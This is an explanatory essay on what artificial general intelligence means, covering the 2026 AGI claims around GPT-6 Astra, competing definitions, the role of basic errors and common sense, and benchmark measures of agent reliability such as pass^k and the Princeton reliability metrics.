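# Robustness and common sense as requirements for artificial general intelligence

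## What people mean by artificial general intelligence

Most people who use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would agree that it means a machine with roughly the breadth of human mental ability, unlike a chess program or a face-recognition system, which has one narrow skill. They disagree about how good the machine has to be, at which tasks, compared with which people, and whether it may still make mistakes that an ordinary adult would not make. Some researchers think a machine that fails at everyday questions is not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do. Others think such mistakes matter only to the extent that they lower the machine's average performance, economic output or speed of learning.

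### The claims of September 2026

The disagreement gained a concrete case on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In an interview about the model, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) reprints the full post, which also gives the number of Nvidia chips used in the training and the number still to come.

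AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Brockman more or less admitted this when he told reporters, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (it had done so in an earlier agreement with Microsoft) and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term.

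In March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Huang took AGI to mean the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post did not mention this definition. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recounts that on an earnings call in late August, less than two weeks before the post, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Limiting AGI to certain tasks seems inconsistent with the word "general" in its name.

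Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, but that doesn't settle whether his claim is true. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that, astounding as the models are, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had recently asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because the anecdote is about an earlier model, it doesn't count against Astra, but it shows the kind of shortcoming people have in mind when they don't believe that AGI is here.

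### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Astra is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which word comes next. Companies then train these models further to follow instructions and solve problems. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that prediction is a special skill, because predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, and a model that has acquired both can attempt an open-ended range of requests.

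An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. A person gives it a goal, and it works in steps, using the result of each to choose the next, until it reaches the goal or stops short of it. Fried reports that in OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

To do any of this, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its state and carries out its actions. AGI Society describes how Astra scored markedly higher on the same test with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests than with one that did not. So "Astra is AGI" might be a claim about the model alone, or about the model with the most favourable harness OpenAI can give it.

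It is also unclear which model the AGI claims refer to. Within days of those claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a stronger internal model produced the solution and that Astra then formalised and checked it. As AGI Society says, several systems together may be able to do something that none of them can do alone.

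A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Researchers have proposed many benchmarks as signs of general intelligence, but none is generally accepted as a test for AGI. Examples include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid for. ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the best-known current benchmarks, warns that even a top score on it would not prove that a system is AGI.

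### From breadth to superhuman ability

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. His description combines comparison with the brain, breadth of knowledge and usefulness at work, while later definitions have tended to pick one of the three.

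The term caught on independently of Gubrud's article. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel worried that this was too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he "didn't love it tremendously" but found the other suggestions worse. He learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the resulting book, offers the term as a name for work that had none, and distinguishes that work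 from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence "in the short term".

At that point, the term "artificial general intelligence" marked a contrast with narrow systems such as Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. According to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, people adopted the term because they felt the field had lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, heard it as a put-down of everyone working on more limited problems, some of which later helped advance machine intelligence. Both recollections appear in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

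Since then the meaning has changed in two ways. The first is that it no longer covers physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions narrowed first to mental tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

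Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability. Breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator outperforms people but only at arithmetic, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, judging by breadth alone. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades performance from "No AI" to "Superhuman" and separately marks a system as narrow or general. They did not settle which tasks, or how many, make a system general, so the scale organizes the disagreement but leaves much of it unresolved.

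### Four families of definition

Most definitions now in use belong to one of four families, which differ in what one would have to measure.

- Economic output: AGI does most paid work better than people do.
- Match to human mental abilities: AGI is as capable as a person across the whole range of things human minds do.
- Efficiency of learning: AGI picks up unfamiliar skills from about as little experience as a person needs.
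- Dependable performance: AGI has broad abilities and does not make basic errors, meaning mistakes on tasks that nearly every competent adult gets right.

The standard economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do better than humans, not just match them, and must work without close supervision. It can still do some jobs badly, and its abilities outside paid work don't count. Huang's criterion of building a billion-dollar company is also economic, but it requires only one achievement, which a machine might manage while being useless at most jobs.

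OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI, so anyone who wanted to hold Brockman to his employer's definition would first have to choose one. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which refers to ability and doesn't mention work. The company's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps AGI in the mission but doesn't define it. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, compares these principles with the 2018 charter and concludes that OpenAI has toned down the idea of AGI as the holy grail.

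Some definitions compare AI with human abilities. Roytburg quotes a widely cited one, which requires an AI to match or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have turned that comparison into a numerical score. Other definitions focus on learning, and the main influence on these is François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar criticism of today's models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better. Marcus and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, have both proposed definitions that allow few or no basic errors.

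Some cognitive scientists would decline to choose among the four families. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners. If she is right, each family describes something real, but the word "general" does not refer to any single thing.

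An imaginary case shows how much the families of definitions differ. Suppose a system proves theorems that specialists had given up on, and does most desk jobs and much other paid work better than the people who now do them. But when a user explains that the only key to the garden shed is locked inside it and asks how to get the ladder out, the system advises unlocking the shed with that key.

Under an economic definition, this system is AGI. The ladder mistake costs little money, and such mistakes would change the verdict only if they spoiled so much paid work that people outperformed the system again. A system that was good only at proofs would not qualify, since very few people prove theorems for a living. An examiner comparing the system with human mental abilities would rate it very highly in mathematics and poorly in everyday reasoning, but could not reach a verdict until someone decided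 whether the first can make up for the second. Someone who defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns would find both the theorems and the ladder inconclusive, and would ask how much practice the system needed to get good at proofs and how it handles tasks it has never practised. Under a definition that requires dependable performance, the system is not AGI, because almost any adult can see that the key is out of reach. Someone still has to decide how many such mistakes are too many, since people also make silly mistakes when they are tired.

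### Consistency, robustness and common sense

The shed answer is a basic error, a term that covers several kinds of fault. Researchers use "reliability" as the general term for how dependably a system does what it can do, and two of its parts are worth keeping separate.

Consistency means getting the same outcome when a task is repeated under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a user who asks one the shed question ten times, word for word, may get eight sensible replies and two foolish ones. Such a model can answer the question correctly, but not reliably.

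Robustness means maintaining performance when irrelevant details change. Replacing the ladder with a lawnmower, or mentioning that the key is made of brass, leaves the problem the same. A system that always answers the ladder version correctly and then gets the lawnmower version wrong is consistent on each wording but not robust. The advice should change when a new detail is relevant, such as when the user adds that a window is open at the back.

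Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that adults share, together with the ability to draw ordinary conclusions from it. For example, it includes recognizing that a person outside a locked shed cannot pick up a key that is inside. A system could lack common sense and still give consistent answers. If asked ten times how that person could get a ladder or a lawnmower out of the shed, it could wrongly recommend using the key every time.

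One usually can't tell from a single bad answer which fault caused it. Halperin said only that he had to sit there during his three hours with the playlists. The model might have done the same step differently on each attempt, been thrown off by a small change in the song listings, or failed to understand what a person moving their music would want.

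## Why some definitions rule out basic errors

People who require AGI to be dependable disagree about much else. Gary Marcus has spent years criticising AI companies, while Demis Hassabis chairs a leading laboratory and expects AGI soon. Neither would call a machine AGI if it did brilliant work but failed at something easy. Their requirements differ slightly, and a well-known scale from Hassabis's laboratory is more lenient than either.

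### Marcus and Hassabis

In 2022 Marcus defined AGI as any flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed those of people. *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* defended this definition the following year against one by Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had helped to popularise the term. Legg now took AGI to mean "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and thought it was not far off. Marcus saw this as a downgrade. He pointed out that most people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator because it beat the average person, or even the best person. People expect a calculator to be right every time. Similarly, he argued, an AGI should do what people ask of it, decline what it can't do, and be able to tell which requests it can't handle.

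The calculator argument seems to require more reliability than Marcus's definition does. An AGI only as reliable as people would get long multiplications wrong about as often as they do, and Marcus says no AGI worthy of the name would do that. The argument is also about what buyers want from a tool, and a pocket calculator meets that standard without having any general intelligence.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an interview in which Hassabis listed reasoning, planning and long-term memory as gaps and added that models were "not consistent across the board". He gave examples of this inconsistency in a podcast transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*. He said models had won gold medals at the International Math Olympiad, whose questions only the world's top students can do, yet made fairly trivial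 mistakes in logic when a question was posed in a certain way. They also couldn't play a decent game of chess.

Hassabis made the same complaint on 3 December 2026, in a public conversation with MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, which *What does it mean to be a scientist* (Zewe, 2026) describes. According to an edited Chinese transcript, Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he thinks AGI may be only a few years away but that today's systems still fall short of it in two ways. They do very well on some hard tasks but make mistakes on basic problems, and they lack real originality. To illustrate the second gap, he said that coming up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, is often much harder than proving it.

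Only the first gap concerns basic errors. Almost nobody could have come up with the Riemann hypothesis, or invented a game as good as Go, which was Hassabis's example in Fridman's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025). A machine without that kind of originality might still match an ordinary adult. Requiring it is a little odd if AGI means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Hassabis uses the term in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

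Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean more than getting the same result when a task is repeated. He also seems to want even performance across tasks, which a model lacks if it wins medals but loses at chess, and robustness, which it lacks if it fails when a question is reworded.

Hassabis has also proposed a test in which experts should need months to find a weakness in an AGI. The experts could look wherever they suspected a weakness, whereas an examiner ordinarily chooses the questions beforehand. The result would be how long they took, rather than the share of questions the system got right. A system with flaws could therefore pass if they were hard enough to find. The result would depend heavily on who the experts were and what they counted as a weakness, since a chess player might find one in an afternoon where a lawyer had found none.

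### The "Levels of AGI" and the word "most"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the details of the Google DeepMind scale. Legg is one of the colleagues. Above "No AI", the scale has five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
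| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the scale compares a system's written English with that of literate, fluent speakers. A system counts as general at a given level only if it reaches that level on "most" cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. They judged these systems Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not yet at mathematics or getting facts right.

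The rule allows basic errors in two ways. A Competent AGI can be worse than the median on some tasks. It can also make bizarre mistakes within a task, as long as its results are better than those of half of skilled adults, because a percentile doesn't show what kind of mistakes were made. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew better than most people but sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers, which hardly any adult would do. They still rated it Expert at its narrow task, but said that such failures kept it from being Exceptional. By contrast, Marcus or Hassabis might have treated a comparable mistake by a general system as disqualifying.

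Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, partly because individual people have uneven abilities too and we still call them generally intelligent. But they also write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Taken literally, this would make "most" mean nearly "all". They resolve this by supposing that, after enough testing, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or atypical to matter in practice, whereas Hassabis complains that people keep finding failures on easy things.

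### One success and every case

Some of the disagreement is about what examples can prove. One success is enough to show that a system can solve a certain kind of problem, as long as it wasn't luck. But no number of successes can prove that the system never fails at that kind of problem, because there are always cases nobody has tried, and a single failure refutes the claim. This is why companies and their critics can trade examples indefinitely. The company shows a genuine medal-winning proof, and the critic shows an equally genuine screenshot of a ridiculous answer.

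Testing can at least give an upper bound on a system's error rate. A system that gets 1 question in 100 wrong has about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of answering 300 in a row correctly, so 300 correct answers in a row are decent evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence of an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 correct answers in a row, on questions that resemble the ones users will really ask.

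Anyone who makes dependability part of the definition of AGI can rule a system out with one example of failure, but can never be certain that a system qualifies. They need to say how much error they would tolerate, or how long they would search for errors before giving up. Hassabis's test specifies how long to search.

### What a basic error is evidence of

If a student hands in a proof of a hard theorem but can't add two fractions, the teacher will suspect that the proof isn't the student's own. Many critics reason the same way about AI. They argue that a system that solves a hard problem by understanding it should also solve easier problems that depend on the same understanding.

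In his 2025 essay *On Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, gave OpenAI's model o3 an altered version of an old riddle. In the original, a surgeon can't operate on an injured boy because the boy is the surgeon's son, even though his father is elsewhere. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In the altered version, the surgeon says that he or she *can* operate, and Mollick asked o3 how this was possible. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. This version has nothing to solve, so the model had apparently recognised the riddle and given the usual answer. If so, it would probably have answered the original from memory as well.

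Melanie Mitchell's Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that researchers reported on in 2018. It was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images. Its accuracy did not reveal this. Mitchell also points out that in people, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills. Exams designed for people rely on assumptions like this, which are not safe to apply to AI.

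In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

We should be careful about inferring understanding from success, but that leaves open how much to infer from failure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that strange errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. They would if a machine's abilities came in a fixed order from easy to hard, as a person's very roughly do, but we don't need to assume that. Without that assumption, an excellent IQ score is no evidence of broad ability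 either. This reasoning seems right. o3's answer to the surgeon riddle is good evidence of how it handled that riddle, but to learn whether it handles other questions the same way, one would have to alter many of them and check its answers.

A second argument for the requirement is that users need to know when they can trust an answer. This argument doesn't depend on what understanding is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The people's and models' final ratings often matched. But when the evidence on a source was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating even if the input flagged the uncertainty. Someone who saw only the models' ratings would not know which ones to double-check.

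A reader's comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, compares this with asking a philosophy professor, who could say roughly where their own answers might be weak. Morris and colleagues likewise include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs. Under this argument, a system must warn when it might be wrong. A system that said "I'm not sure about this one" before each of its mistakes would meet that requirement even if it made just as many.

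The third argument is that a system must be dependable to work unattended. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't notice or undo its mistakes, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. Someone has to watch it, as Basil Halperin did for three hours while GPT-5.6 moved his playlists. By this argument, even an economic definition like the one in OpenAI's charter, which specifies "highly autonomous" systems, requires some dependability. But four researchers have argued that a language model need not act on its own to be intelligent, comparing it to the Oracle of Delphi, who spoke only when asked a question. On their view, a system might be generally intelligent but too unreliable to leave unattended.

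### People err too

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in an early 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. A University of California article by Johnson quotes Chen on the "common misconception that AGI must be perfect", which no individual human is. Chen and colleagues would judge machines as we judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour, which they sort into tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two.

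They apply the same standard to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. In a reply quoted by Daily Nous readers, they say that it is becoming less common, and that people too have "false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions" and often assert them confidently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who judged by breadth alone, had argued similarly about the flaws of 2023's models. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth isn't enough, because a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough for its generality to count.

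Some critics accept that people make mistakes but deny that machines make the same sort. In the Daily Nous discussion, Elisa Freschi objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a likeness to human error that she thinks isn't there. Mitchell writes in the Yale Review that models make mistakes "in bizarre and unpredictable ways". One might reply that human mistakes would also look bizarre to a non-human. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal to us when they have arrowheads pointing in different directions, even after we have measured them. Because everyone makes this error, we don't think of it as basic.

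One objection to this standard is that it depends on human peculiarities. Questions count as easy because people find them easy, but a test based on what is easy for machines could include multiplying nine-digit numbers, which nearly every adult would fail. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues mention that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody faults humans for being unable to do the same. But as Daniel Story pointed out at Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues started with the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Since they chose human tasks as the standard, they have little basis for objecting when someone judges a machine by it. The word "almost" does allow them to excuse some failures, much as "most" does for Morris and colleagues.

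The list of mistakes that people make also matters for a practical reason. Offices, hospitals and courts have had a long time to build checks against those mistakes, but they have fewer checks against mistakes that no employee has ever made.

A subtler defence uses the distinction, made famous by the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do with it on a given occasion). An adult who adds up a restaurant bill wrongly after a long day still knows how to add. Similarly, a model that gives a silly answer may have the relevant ability but have failed to use it. We know the adult was tired, though, and can ask again in the morning. To defend the model like this, one would have to say what caused the error and show that it goes away when the cause is removed. This is sometimes possible. For example, Morris and colleagues note that a system may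 do worse in practice than it could because most users don't know how to prompt it well. But a prompt that works only because it gives away the answer wouldn't show competence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in their reply to the Nature comment, also accuse its side of weakening the historical meaning of "AGI", which they take to be robust and flexible competence. But the formal version of a definition they cite does not rule out basic errors. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Their formal version is a weighted sum over environments, so success in some can make up for failure in others. The reply's treatment of mathematics is also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues play down AI's solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems, partly because certain problems on the list may have stayed unsolved because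 they were obscure. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is not obscure. Neither objection defeats the argument about trust and reliability.

Mollick compromised by keeping the term "AGI" and adding a word for the flaw. By "Jagged AGI" he meant systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, yet unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to figure out where they are useful. This may be a fair description, but in the second half of it he concedes the argument about trust.

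### Three readings of the requirement

"An AGI must not make basic errors" could mean that it makes no errors, that it makes no more errors than people do, or that it makes no errors of a kind people don't make. Much of the disagreement arises because one side attacks one of these readings while the other side defends a different one.

It is hard to find anyone who requires a general intelligence to make no errors at all. Chen and colleagues have refuted that requirement, because it would exclude every human being. Marcus comes closest to it with his calculator example, but even his definition requires only reliability comparable to that of humans.

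That definition fits the requirement that a machine make no more errors than people do. Human error is no objection to this requirement, because the human error rate is the standard for the machine. It is difficult to choose which people to compare the machine with, and under what conditions. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults but leave open whether those adults may use tools. This matters because an ordinary person knows much more with a search engine than without one.

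Hassabis's complaint about basic problems is closer to the demand that a system make no errors of a kind people don't make. Suppose people get 2 questions in 100 wrong, by misremembering or rushing. One system gets 3 in 100 wrong in the same ways. Another gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong, but its mistakes include telling people to unlock a shed with the key that is locked inside it. The first system makes too many errors, but only of kinds people make. The second makes one-twentieth as many errors as people, but Hassabis's complaint would still apply to it.

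Even this demand needs some tolerance. People sometimes look for the glasses they are wearing, so an inhuman error has to be one that nearly every competent adult would avoid *when paying attention*. If enough users ask a system enough questions, somebody will eventually encounter such an error, however rare these errors are. Taken strictly, the demand might therefore be almost as hard to satisfy as perfection. This is a reason to prefer a version like Hassabis's, which is based on how hard errors are to find.

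### Mistakes that users can't spot

Suppose a system can prove hard theorems but gives a wrong or outdated answer to one in ten questions about how and when to vote. It fails if the definition requires perfection. If it only has to do as well as people, whether it passes may depend on whether those people are election officials or the voter's neighbours. A neighbour could easily give out last year's deadline, so many of the system's wrong answers may be errors that people make too.

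The argument about trust fully applies to them, though. Anyone who reads the shed answer can see that the key is out of reach, but someone who asks a chatbot for the registration deadline usually doesn't know it, and may discover the error only after the deadline has passed.

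## Measuring whether a system succeeds every time

Someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline, and can't tell whether the answer is right, needs it to be right every time. Most benchmark scores instead measure the share of tasks a system completes on average, which doesn't show whether it fails occasionally on every task or constantly on a few.

### Passing once and passing every time

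Suppose System A has a 90% chance of success on every task in a benchmark, while System B always succeeds on half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the others. Both average 90%. If each system attempts every task eight times, System A has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding all eight times on any given task. System B is certain to do so on half of the tasks and has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) on each of the rest, for an average of about 58%.

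Researchers call this pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of success on a task, then pass^k for that task is p^k, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. At eight attempts, both systems have a pass@8 above 99.999%, so they would look flawless by that measure.

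The right measure depends on whether anyone can pick out the good attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a system try a hundred times and keep the one proof that works, so pass@k fairly describes how useful the system is to her. An airline whose agent handles the same refund request from thousands of customers can't keep the best conversation and discard the others.

The average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate pass^k. Raising the average to the power of k gives the right answer only if the system has the same chance of success on every task. Otherwise, the result is too low. If System C always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, its pass^k is 90% for every k. So a system with an average of 90% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. System C is also perfectly consistent, but it could still make basic errors.

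Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a system succeeds in six runs out of eight, those runs form 28 possible pairs, and in 15 of the pairs both runs succeeded. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate would give 56%, but this method overestimates pass^2 slightly on average.

### Customer service as a test

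Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state, so an agent that is polite but books the wrong flight fails. The retail half has 115 tasks, such as returns and address changes, in a shop with 1,000 orders and 15 software tools for the agent, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. The other half concerns an airline.

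GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%, meaning that if eight customers made the same request, the chance of it serving all eight correctly was, on average, less than one in four. Models have improved greatly since then, and a larger study from Princeton University examines whether their consistency has improved as much.

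### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must certify that a machine is safe. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
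| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the instructions are in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how much harm it does when it breaks one |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which measures whether an agent reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that says it is 70% confident after every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for successes and failures, so users can't rely on it to decide which answers to double-check.

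The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% shouldn't get a high score.

The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested the agents on five rewordings of each task, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with altered data formats. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation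 came from things like tiny rounding differences on busy servers. Ordinary users often leave that randomness on, so they might see more variation.

### A formula that had to change

The February 2026 preprint contained a mistake in its most important consistency metric, outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues meant to score an agent 1 on a task if all its runs ended the same way, 0 if half succeeded and half failed, and something in between for other mixtures. But they took the variance of the pass/fail results, divided it by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the ratio from 1.

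For pass/fail results, though, the variance is p(1 − p). The metric's estimator also multiplies it by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, or 1.25 for five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore got 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula raised to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same 0 as one that succeeded three times out of five. As a result, the metric measured only the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

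Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, explains the error and credits four readers with pointing it out. The version published at the ICML conference instead uses (2p − 1)^2, which gives 0.36 for four successes out of five and 0.04 for three. Changing the estimator alone would have made the ratio exactly 1 for every mixed task, so the new formula also divides by 0.25, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have at any success rate.

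The preprint's stated principle was to separate reliability from ability, but the corrected metric doesn't quite do so. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on every task raises its outcome consistency from 0 to 0.64, even if nobody worked on consistency itself. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1.

### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. From run to run, they chose similar kinds of actions but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination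 on GAIA mostly got worse.

As of late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, so an agent's consistency in one kind of work does not reliably predict its consistency in another. The dashboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Greg Brockman to talk of an AGI era.

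The corrected formula gives pass^2, the probability that two attempts at the same task both succeed, from the dashboard's figures. Averaged over both benchmarks, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 71% and an outcome consistency of 0.71, which gives a pass^2 of about 62%. A perfectly consistent agent with that accuracy would score 71%, and one with the same chance of success on every task would score about 51%. GPT-5.5 is roughly midway between the two, so its failures are partly concentrated on particular tasks and partly random.

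The headline comparison between reliability and accuracy calls for some caution. The 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, partly because of how the reliability score works. Every agent gets at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the score has little room to rise. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, better than GPT-5.5's 0.71, because it fails so consistently. The slopes of reliability and accuracy are therefore hard to compare directly. The findings about single metrics are more convincing. A ceiling can't explain the worsening discrimination on GAIA, and discrimination matters a great deal to a user who has to decide which answers to trust.

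### Mistakes in the answer key

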